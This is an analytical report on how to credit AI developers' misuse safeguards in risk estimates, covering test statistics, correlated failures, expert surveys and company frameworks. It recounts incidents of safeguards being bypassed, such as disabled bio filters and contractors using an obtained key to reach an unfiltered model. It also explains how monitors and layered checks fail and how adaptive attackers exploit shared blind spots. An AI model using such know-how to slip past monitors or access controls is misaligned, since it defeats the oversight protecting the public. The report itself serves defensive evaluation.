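Anthropic's most serious published failure involved the contractors who rate its models' answers and test them for weaknesses. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on these contractors' conversations. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The contractors generated about 133 million exchanges during that time. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's biological threat model. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job testing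 the models.

Anthropic had one of its models search the contractors' messages for misuse, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 were deliberate tests of the safeguards. Employees read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judges it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

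The review is reassuring about ordinary contractors but much less so about a careful insider. Even if up to about one in ten of the unread tests were concerning, a random sample of 30 could still have turned up none. An attacker hired as a tester would be hardest to spot in these tests because testers have an excuse for asking dangerous questions. The employees apparently read none of the 757 conversations from Anthropic's own teams, where a malicious employee's requests would have appeared.

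The failure seems to have been accidental, but it gave everyone on the platforms an opportunity for deliberate misuse. The same setting disabled both the filter and the records that could have revealed the problem. Anthropic has since concluded that other such gaps are more likely than it had thought. It also raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low, because the original had overlooked these platforms.

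A second failure on the same platforms was deliberate. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biological filters. The route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. This may be the same breach as the private forum's use of Mythos Preview, which also involved a contractor, so an analyst should check before counting them as two incidents.

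The quick response deserves some credit, but only for harm that would have happened after the tip. If misuse continues for 14 days before anyone notices, cutting the response time from a day to 90 minutes shortens the exposure by about 6 percent. Faster detection would shorten it much more.

Anthropic was also slow to detect failures in its internal cybersecurity tests. According to a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These incidents involved model behaviour rather than misuse by people, but an insider could have exploited the same lack of timely review.

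Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable AI agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls would put a technical barrier where the company now relies on each employee's care, so risk estimates should credit them only once they work.

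Published incidents can't be turned into a failure rate, because companies that look harder find more, and a company that publishes none may have had more or fewer than one that does publish. But the published incidents do show that failures can last for months without anyone inside the company noticing, so a lack of reported failures doesn't mean that staff rules are working.

### What staff accounts and current rules add

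Employees sometimes describe how seriously their company takes its rules. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team on controlling future AI systems, wrote when he left in May 2024 that the company had come to put products ahead of safety culture and processes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Such accounts can indicate where to look for shortcuts, but they don't measure how often staff break rules.

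Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes confusion inside the company about what its ASL-3 security standard required. ASL-3 is the set of protections Anthropic adopted for models that might help make biological weapons. Some people thought the standard should prevent even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing model weights, while others thought it did not cover such insiders. If staff disagree about what a rule requires, an analyst can't tell from a high compliance rate which risk the rule reduces.

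The written standard supported the less demanding reading. On 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to cover. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the biological threat that ASL-3 addressed came from large numbers of people getting unrestricted access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Anthropic also reasoned that the few employees capable of stealing the model did not significantly change the risk.

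That reasoning is plausible if a thief keeps the weights, but not if the thief publishes them, because one employee could then give everyone access. Karnofsky thought protection against sophisticated employees with authorised access was unrealistic in the time available. An analyst should accept that judgement and give ASL-3 little or no credit against such insiders, even if it works against other thieves.

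When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it announced two-party authorisation for access to model weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems where the weights are stored. The limits can work even if an employee doesn't cooperate. If the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes could leave each day, copying them out would take 100 days, which would give the security team time to notice. How much credit the limits deserve in a risk estimate depends on who can raise them and whether that person needs someone else's approval.

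Version 3.0 sets a more demanding goal for AI that could greatly speed up research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. It recommends that developers show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use their models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone, including the chief executive. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone, so it should get no credit in a risk estimate until a developer puts the controls in place and tests them.

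The policy also lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and requires quarterly updates to the board. Reports can expose shortcuts that a log would miss. But the number of reports can't serve as a compliance rate, because an increase may mean that staff are breaking more rules or that they are more willing to report breaches. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges some breaches in the policy's first year, including tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company considered the risk minimal, but leaving out a technique could make a dangerous model look safe.

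### How long a rule lasts

A developer can drop a rule even if everybody follows it. Crediting the rule for a full year assumes that it lasts all year. If a rule prevents USD 1 million of harm a month and the developer drops it after four months, the correct credit for the year is USD 4 million, not USD 12 million.

If nobody knows when a rule might end, the estimate can include the chance that it does. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance at the end of each month that the company drops the rule. The rule would then be in force for an average of about 9.2 months of the coming year, and the expected credit would be USD 9.2 million. The 5 percent is invented, and a company's past changes are a poor guide to its next one, but leaving the chance out means assuming it is zero.

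Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons capability, for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, has no cyber threshold either. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's analysis of the company's risk assessment, the assessment has no cyber chapter or rating, although cyber incidents account for much of what changed in it.

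Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP removed an unfinished plan for a cyber threshold, not a working one. Version 2.2 mentioned AI that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks, but stated that the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards were still unclear. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company was only assessing the capability and had never made it a formal category. An analyst therefore had no credit to withdraw, but lost a reason to expect a binding cyber rule later.

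Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite as a whole: it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone. None explains why cyber disappeared. Williams and Freund suggest Anthropic may have decided that cyberattacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. A footnote in version 3.0 fits this explanation because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of society. But Anthropic has not confirmed it, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), considers that argument and still finds the continued omission odd.

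Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, although no cyber rule in its policy required this. While the restriction lasted, an analyst could give it the same credit as a mandatory one. But Anthropic could have lifted it without breaking or changing the policy, so the analyst would have had less reason to assume it would last a year.

Anthropic also has a separate framework for its legal obligations, which does cover cyber risk. California's SB-53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes. This makes it riskier for a company to ignore its own rule. The company can still change the rule, but it must publish any significant change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A legal duty to follow a rule is therefore better evidence that the company will follow it than that the rule will last.

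Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that rigid rules can create pressure to declare that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Both arguments count against crediting a rule for years ahead. If a company revises its policy whenever it learns more, anyone estimating risk has to be ready to revise the credit they give that policy.

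### Expiry dates and reassessment

One remedy is to give each credit an expiry date. The developer might claim the credit for three months, then lose it unless new tests show that staff still follow the rule and that the rule still works. This would catch cases where staff gradually start taking shortcuts even though the written policy hasn't changed. Credits should expire sooner for rules that depend on daily attention than for limits built into software.

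An expiry date would have helped with Anthropic's missing filters only if the tests had covered the right systems. The gap lasted eleven months, and a quarterly check of every route to the models could have cut it to about three months. But the company had overlooked the contractor platforms in its February assessment, so a check limited to the routes on that list would have missed the gap. Before each renewal, somebody has to look for new ways to reach the model.

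Another remedy is to reassess the credit whenever the rule changes, as *R-BED* proposes for major changes to a system. Anthropic released five versions of its policy, 3.0 to 3.4, in 134 days, or about one every five weeks after the first. Redoing the whole risk estimate each time would be wasteful, because Anthropic describes some of the changes as clarifications and others concerned external review. Instead, someone who doesn't own the policy could check which credits depend on the changed text and reassess only those.

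Reassessing whenever a written rule changes would have caught the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders immediately. With a quarterly expiry date, it could have gone unnoticed for three months. Reassessment alone would not have caught the contractor gap, because nobody had changed a written rule.

Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with its published risk reports or to track and report noteworthy deviations. It publishes those reports every three to six months, so an estimate could keep crediting a practice for months after it has changed. The company must publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect, so outside analysts may get no warning. If a new version weakens a rule, analysts should suspend the credit for that rule from the version's effective date and restore only as much as new evidence supports.

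## How much evidence a credited number needs

A developer that has to renew a credit every few months needs to know how many tests are enough. If nobody gets past the control in any test, a short calculation gives the number. It is harder to decide what counts as one test, and what to do about the parts of the estimate that nobody can test.

### A run of clean tests

Suppose testers submit fake applications for access and the reviewers refuse every one. A poor check could produce the same result by luck. If the check wrongly approves a share *p* of such applications, the chance that it refuses all *n* of them is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would have made the clean run less than 5 percent likely, so the developer needs enough tests that:

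(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

A check that fails 10 percent of the time has a 5.2 percent chance of getting through 28 tests without a failure, and a 4.7 percent chance of getting through 29. After 29 clean tests, the developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10 percent. This means that a check with a failure rate of 10 percent or more would pass all 29 tests less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that this particular check has a 95 percent chance of having a failure rate below 10 percent, because that also depends on how good such checks usually are.

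Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives nearly the same bound. For the chemical plants that ran 5 to 12 clean drills for each alarm, 5 drills could rule out only failure rates above 45 percent for a single alarm, and 12 could rule out only rates above 22 percent.

Failures make the required number of tests climb quickly:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
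|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1.5% | 199 | 315 | 418 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The middle row matches the illustrative exposure target from the cyber model. If a developer runs 199 tests and the reviewers approve one impostor, the observed failure rate is 0.5 percent, but the upper bound rises from 1.5 to 2.4 percent. The developer should set the number of tests in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the bound looks good enough will eventually reach that point by luck. The developer also can't repair the flaw that the impostor exploited and keep the other 198 results, because they describe the old check. The repaired check needs a new run.

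The upper bound is the right figure for judging whether a check might fail often enough to breach a limit. It is too pessimistic as a best estimate, and the observed failure rate of zero is too optimistic. A common compromise is to treat every failure rate as equally likely at first, then update on the test results. After 29 tests without a failure, this gives an average failure rate of 1 ÷ 31, or 3.2 percent. An analyst who simulates the risk can draw failure rates from the whole updated distribution instead of choosing a single value.

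### What counts as one test

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how easily an evaluator can count too many independent tests. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 test prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses out of 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate how often a single response was harmful, which is closer to what users would experience. A developer that lets each test applicant apply five times must likewise choose between measuring the share of applications it approves and the share of applicants who eventually get in. The second is usually the one that matters for risk.

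Tests that resemble each other also provide less information. Suppose the developer submits 300 applications, 25 for each of 12 cover stories. If reviewers see through one version of a story, they will probably see through the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tests per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4 and the 300 applications count as about 88 independent ones. If none of them gets through, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 percent to about 3.3 percent. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modeling the dependence statistically when it is large.

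The loss is greater when testers learn as they go. If a tester changes each application in response to the last refusal, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one test. If 12 red teams each submit 25 applications this way and none gets in, the developer has 12 clean tests rather than 300, and the upper bound on a campaign's chance of success is 22 percent.

A good red team's failure can be stronger evidence than a long run of clean scripted tests, so using better testers doesn't necessarily put the developer at a disadvantage. Suppose a team gets past weak checks in 90 percent of its campaigns and past strong ones in 10 percent. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely against a strong check as against a weak one. If the team instead beats strong checks 85 percent of the time, the ratio is only 1.5, and a failure is only slight evidence that the check is strong.

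In Kaur's account, the required ratio depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who considers a wrong approval 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds, needs evidence of at least 100 to 1. Three independent failed campaigns by the first team would provide 729 to 1. But they would be evidence only that the check is "strong" as defined here, meaning that such a team still beats it in a tenth of its campaigns, so they couldn't justify a failure rate of 1.5 percent. The developer also has to try the team against a check with known weaknesses first, because a team that finds nothing may simply be a poor one.

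### Tests and real attempts

The bound applies only to attempts like those in the tests, however many tests a developer runs. If all the testers use forged passports and all the attackers use stolen accounts, 2,995 tests in which no tester got in provide no bound on how many attackers will.

Kaur measured a gap of this kind for AI models by comparing two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were at least three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that would show whether the test prompts resemble attacks. Developers can test access checks more realistically because they can model test applications on the fraudulent ones they have caught, although these don't include the applications that fooled them.

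An exact match isn't necessary if the tests are harder for the control than real attempts would be. For example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the uplift model, requires red-teamers who are on average more competent than novice attackers. This requirement can plausibly be met, since the paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than USD 30,000. But it would be very hard to hire a team that is better at fraud than a criminal gang and allowed to use the gang's methods.

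An adaptive adversary weakens the bound further, because the formula treats *p* as a fixed property of the check. Suppose one cover story in 200 reliably fools the reviewers. A run of 199 random tests has a 37 percent chance of missing it. Once an attacker finds the story and sells it, every buyer gets in, and the failure rate the developer measured no longer applies. Clean tests are therefore much better evidence that the check will stop people who each try something once than that it will stop people who share what they learn.

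### When controls fail together

Developers often rely on several controls so that none of them has to be very good. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says of this approach that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If two controls each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in 1 percent of attempts. Supporting a joint failure rate of 1 percent would take 299 clean tests of the two controls together. A developer who assumes independence could apparently support the same rate with 29 clean tests of each control, 58 in total, but the reduction comes entirely from that assumption.

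*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the safety systems of the Large Hadron Collider, separates the failures that share a cause from the rest. The chance that both controls fail is then:

Joint failure = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

Here q_cc is the chance that a common cause defeats both controls, and q₁ and q₂ are their failure rates when it doesn't occur. If a tenth of each control's failures share a cause, q_cc is 1 percent and q₁ and q₂ are each about 9.1 percent, so the chance that both controls fail is about 1.8 percent. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor.

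| Each control fails | Both fail, if independent | If a tenth of failures share a cause | If half of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.50% |

If a tenth of the failures are shared, the joint failure rate nearly doubles for the weaker pair of controls and rises about elevenfold for the stronger pair. Improving each control therefore helps less and less unless the developer also removes the shared causes of failure. The weaker pair meets the illustrative target of 1.5 percent if its failures are independent but misses it if a tenth of them are shared.

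The error from assuming that safeguards fail independently grows with every layer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the appeal of layered safety with five independent techniques that each fail 1 percent of the time, which gives a joint failure rate of one in ten billion. If a single event defeated all five once in 10,000 times, the joint failure rate would be about a million times higher.

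A stolen approved account is probably the most important common cause of failure in AI access schemes. It passes the identity check because a real customer has already passed it. It may also draw less suspicion from monitoring, and in schemes such as OpenAI's, the model refuses fewer of its requests. Suppose the check lets in 10 percent of attackers and the monitor misses 20 percent of misuse on ordinary accounts. Multiplying these rates gives 2 percent. But if a fifth of the attackers who get in are using stolen approved accounts, and the monitor misses 80 percent of their misuse, the total is (0.02 × 0.8) + (0.08 × 0.2), or 3.2 percent, half of it from stolen accounts.

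Other common causes of failure are more mundane. Two developers may buy identity checks from the same supplier, so a forgery that gets past one developer's check will also get past the other's. A single setting may switch off both a filter and its logs, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Two reviewers trained on the same manual may miss the same lie. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a well-known software precedent for this last problem. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write separate versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases.

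Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a similar pattern when AI models judged whether actions proposed by AI agents were dangerous. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 percent of the dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1 percent of the time, but they did so 5.2 percent of the time. One judge combined with a fixed set of rules missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected under independence. The test used agent actions rather than access applications, and no attacker was adapting to the safeguards. Yang warns that the second pair's near-independence offers no assurance against someone who targets the cases that both miss.

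Yang's results are also evidence against rating a control by its accuracy alone. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent but caught nothing that a panel of three AI judges had missed. A crude blocklist missed 86 percent of dangerous actions by itself but caught a few that such panels let through. This suggests that a second check in an access scheme should use different information from the first. A reviewer who has inspected a passport learns more by phoning the applicant's employer on an independently found number than by inspecting a second document that the same forger could supply.

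### What expert surveys can supply

Tests can't measure how many attackers there are or how many could buy a stolen account, so analysts ask experts. Some surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. How useful the result is depends heavily on the question asked.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early survey of AI safety measures. Seventy-six of the 303 invited experts rated 27 measures. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks scored relatively low. Only 9 percent of respondents called them infeasible, but that was the highest share for any measure. The vetted-access schemes of 2026 have since shown that such checks are feasible for at least some customers.

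Uuk and colleagues told the experts they surveyed to assume that each measure was legally required, well executed and competently overseen. This is a sensible way to compare policy ideas, but anyone estimating risk has to find out much of what the experts were told to assume. A high score for staff rules under those conditions would not show whether staff follow them. The survey measured perceived effectiveness, and Uuk and colleagues call for data on incident rates and outcomes to check it.

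For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure, in three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts judged the desirability and feasibility of most measures uncertain, and became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on actors were among the least promising measures. Voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks came out best.

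The experts who gave restrictions on actors a low rating were judging whether government measures were desirable, feasible and likely to change developers' incentives. Their rating is not a low credit for access checks, because an access check could work well at one company even if Congress would never require it.

The most tempting number to credit comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from late 2025. The experts estimated the probability of different levels of harm from 24 AI risks over five years. For weapons and cyberattacks, they put the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or USD 100 billion of damage, at 21 percent if organisations and governments added no further AI-specific precautions, and at 12 percent with "pragmatic mitigations".

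The study does not support giving any particular control a credit of 43 percent, the figure an analyst would get by dividing the two estimates. Saeri and colleagues described the second scenario only as pragmatic and cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different sets of policies. The experts did not rate identity checks or staff rules separately. They assessed severity only for risks within their expertise, so fewer than 272 people contributed to the figures for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues present their percentages as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies, and the fall to 12 percent may be partly because a risk that starts high has more room to drop.

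Experts in the study who expected mitigations to help still estimated that more than half of the risk would remain, so analysts should be wary of any developer that claims its whole package of mitigations removes 99 percent of the risk.

A narrower question gives a more usable answer. Murray and colleagues ask about one factor of their risk model at a time, and they define an AI system as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. A similarly narrow question about an access check might be, "Of 100 fraud groups that try to get an approved account this year, how many will have one within 30 days?" The answer would still be an opinion, but it could be used directly in the risk equation, and later evidence could prove it wrong.

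Language models can answer such questions quickly and cheaply, as they did for most scenarios in the cyber study, but for now they look more useful for ranking scenarios by risk than for estimating how large each risk is. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared simulated and human panels' estimates of the chance that someone could develop malware with AI help. A panel based on Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the tasks by risk in the same order as the human experts, but its estimates differed from those of one human panel by 12.8 percentage points on average. A gap of that size could hide the difference between an excellent access check and a mediocre one. Even close agreement would show only that the model predicts experts' answers well, since nobody has compared those answers with real outcomes.

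### Combining opinion with tests

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and finds no consensus on the best current methods, even though the EU's code of practice requires developers to use them. It also describes well-calibrated numbers as hard to get from experts. One of the two approaches it compares uses Bayesian networks, which at least let analysts correct a poor initial guess as red-team results and incidents come in.

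In the simplest form of updating, the analyst decides how many tests the experts' opinion is worth. Suppose experts expect a check to approve 20 percent of impostors, and the analyst gives this estimate the weight of ten tests, as if two of ten impostors had already got through. A red team then makes 40 attempts and succeeds twice. The combined estimate is (2 + 2) ÷ (10 + 40), or 8 percent, compared with 5 percent from the tests alone. After 400 attempts and 20 successes, the combined estimate would be 5.4 percent, because the experts' opinion would have little effect.

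A developer can also use this method to play down bad test results with expert opinion. If the experts expected a failure rate of 2 percent and the analyst gave their view the weight of 100 tests, the same two successes in 40 attempts would produce an estimate of 2.9 percent, well below the 5 percent the red team found. A published estimate should therefore state how much weight it gives to expert opinion and why the experts deserve it. A good record on similar questions would be a reason, but seniority wouldn't.

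### Ranking the evidence

For a rule or an access procedure, the kinds of evidence run roughly from weakest to strongest as follows:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Credit it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | What staff are supposed to do | None |
| Proof of operation | Staff were carrying out the procedure when someone looked | None by itself, but it makes testing worthwhile |
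| Audit records | How often staff carried it out over a period, and who got exceptions | A correction to an effect that tests have measured |
| Adversarial tests | How often capable people get past it | A range, for the attackers and routes tested |
| Outcome data | Whether misuse fell because of it | The measured fall, for that kind of misuse |

The first two help show that a safeguard meets the entry conditions for a protection layer, but neither contains information about impostors. Audit records make it possible to adjust a test result for ordinary practice. If a check stops 90 percent of impostors when reviewers complete it, and the records show that they complete it for 80 percent of applications, it stops 72 percent overall. This figure holds only if attackers can't tell which applications will get a shorter review.

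Adversarial tests include the audit studies that researchers have run on company-formation firms. Outcome data rank higher because they can show what people do after being refused. Suppose a provider randomly assigns half of 200,000 sign-up attempts to an identity check, and later confirms fraud on 120 accounts in that group and 200 in the other. The check cut confirmed fraud by 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 25 to 52 percent. If the provider also looks for the refused applicants under other names, it can count those who came back. Its figures would still leave out undetected fraud and fraud that moved to a competitor.

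This ranking doesn't work for rare catastrophes, because there are hardly any outcomes to count. If the expected number of AI-assisted biological attacks were 0.05 a year without a check and 0.025 with it, the chance of a year without an attack would be 95.1 percent without the check and 97.5 percent with it. A developer's clean record is therefore almost no evidence that the check works. For such threats, adversarial tests are the best evidence anyone can get.

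Where expert judgement ranks as evidence depends on whether someone could test the quantity being estimated. If so, expert judgement is a temporary substitute for the test. For quantities that are hard to test, such as the number of attackers who could afford a stolen account, it may remain the main evidence for years, and the estimate should show how much of the final number depends on it.

### A worked entry

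The invented example below uses the same developer as before, which offers approved laboratories a model for advanced questions about viruses. The entry uses the earlier uplift of USD 60 million a year and assumes all of it comes from individuals with less than USD 30,000 and no institution behind them.

The developer hired 61 testers, who worked separately under different false identities. Each could apply for an account up to five times in 30 days and counted as one test. Two obtained an account, which is an observed failure rate of 3.3 percent, with an upper bound of 10 percent (as in the first table) and a lower bound of 0.6 percent. Experts supplied the other two inputs.

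| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Procedure | A reviewer verifies the applicant's identity, phones the institution on an independently found number and assesses the stated purpose |
| Applicants approved under false identities | 3.3% (0.6% to 10%), from tests |
| Attackers who get in with a bought or stolen account | 10% (5% to 20%), from experts |
| Lost help that refused attackers recover from other models | 35% (20% to 50%), from experts |
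| Credit for total risk | USD 34m a year (USD 22m to USD 45m) |
| Credit for the developer's own contribution | USD 52m a year (USD 43m to USD 57m) |
| Assumptions | Testers are at least as capable as the attackers; those who get in are no more dangerous than those refused; refused attackers otherwise work without AI |
| Not covered | States, organised groups, insiders, theft of the model |
| Last test and expiry | 30 November 2026; expires 28 February 2027 |
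| Voiding event | Investigators find an approved account on sale for less than USD 30,000 |

The credit for total risk is USD 60 million × 0.90 × 0.967 × 0.65, or about USD 34 million. The low end of the range uses the least favourable value of each of the three inputs, and the high end uses the most favourable. A simulation would probably give a narrower range, but only if the inputs vary independently. They may not, because a thriving market in accounts could worsen more than one of them at once. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release should use USD 22 million. An analyst who wants the most accurate total should use USD 34 million and report the range.

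The entry expires after three months even if the developer changes nothing, because forgers' methods change. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer needs to evaluate a given set of identity checks only once, which would be reasonable if those methods stayed the same. The event that voids the entry is adapted from their safety case, in which the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets once the price falls below what a novice might pay. For stolen accounts, investigators would watch the price instead. If the people in this entry could afford an account, the credit drops to zero until the developer has closed that route and tested the check again.

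More test applications would do little to improve this estimate. With the experts' best guesses held fixed, varying the false-identity rate across its whole range moves the credit only from USD 35 million to USD 32 million. Varying the share of attackers with bought or stolen accounts moves it from USD 36 million to USD 30 million, and varying the help available from other models moves it from USD 42 million to USD 26 million. The developer would learn more by giving the next red team access to competing models and measuring how much of the lost help those models replace.

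## What developers report and what outsiders can check

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all count access restrictions among the measures that can make a model safe enough to release. None of their safety frameworks credits those restrictions with a percentage reduction in risk. The companies describe the controls, sometimes report how many people they apply to, and then make a qualitative judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can read that judgement but rarely see the evidence behind it.

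### Anthropic's exemptions and risk ratings

Anthropic's policy comes closest to requiring that risk estimates credit mitigations. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to analysing, for each threat, "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", and to discussing how effective the mitigations are, but it can do both without giving any numbers.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed usage terms first among the protections for its less capable models. The terms effectively get no credit in the report's conclusion, because Anthropic judges that these models would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them.

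For stronger models, Anthropic relies mainly on filters that block dangerous biological answers in real time. It uses access control to decide who may use a model without those filters. Staff vet each case by hand. In 2024 Anthropic described such vetting as a "compensating control", so the vetting has to make up for the safeguard that the company has removed. If the filters stop 95 percent of harmful attempts, each exemption raises the risk unless attackers are at most one-twentieth as common in the exempt group as in the general public.

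According to the February report, one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them. Since November 2025, employees of large organisations have needed individual exemptions. Anthropic also offers an unfiltered product to any authorised user with a US Secret or Top Secret clearance. Millions of people hold these clearances, but authorised users can use the product only on isolated government networks.

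Anthropic's description of the vetting includes no refusal rate or results from test applications, and the company redacted some details for public safety. The evidence for the filters is much better. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to USD 45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many dangerous questions, and on average more than 100 have taken part each month. It also pays specialists to watch criminal markets for leaked access keys, especially those from organisations with exemptions. That monitoring could provide evidence about stolen accounts.

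Anthropic concluded in February that its models' contribution to catastrophic biological and chemical risk was "very low but not negligible". According to Mowshowitz, the company's August report estimated that each well-resourced group had a 1 to 10 percent chance of attempting to develop a novel weapon, that each attempt had a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and that a successful weapon had a 5 to 20 percent chance of being used within a decade.

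Multiplying these figures gives between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for each group. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which is ten times higher at both ends and would fit about ten such groups. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. These numbers describe the threat but don't measure how much any control reduces it.

Mowshowitz also points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. When Anthropic later raised its February rating to "low" because of the missing filters on its contractor platforms, readers couldn't tell whether the estimated risk had risen by 10% or tenfold. Even rough numerical limits for each rating would have narrowed the range of possible increases.

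### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The framework lists trust-based access, refusals and monitoring among the possible safeguards against malicious users. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

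Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. This is evidence that the committee's review can delay a release, but it doesn't show how much the committee thinks an access check reduces risk.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced safety cases and a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Because each claim in a safety case needs evidence, a safety case could explicitly credit an access check. OpenAI also reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This figure concerns control of models during training rather than misuse by customers, but an auditor could test it by timing a halt. OpenAI could also report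 how long its staff take to close a misused account.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European law. Its risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They cover internal use only in some cases, for risks from the circumvention of oversight mechanisms. They may therefore not assess ordinary misuse by employees, which is the risk most staff rules address.

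Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, also uses safety cases. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company tests its mitigations and makes the model generally available only if a governance body finds the safety case adequate. Access restrictions can be part of that case. DeepMind's technical safety paper calls for red-team tests of mitigations, but it doesn't specify how much credit access restrictions should get either.

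| Developer | How access controls count | How it expresses the result | Evidence it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Vetting compensates for removing filters | "Very low", "low" | Exemption counts, monitoring of criminal markets, jailbreak bounties |
| OpenAI | One of several safeguards against malicious users | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Safety cases, internal review |
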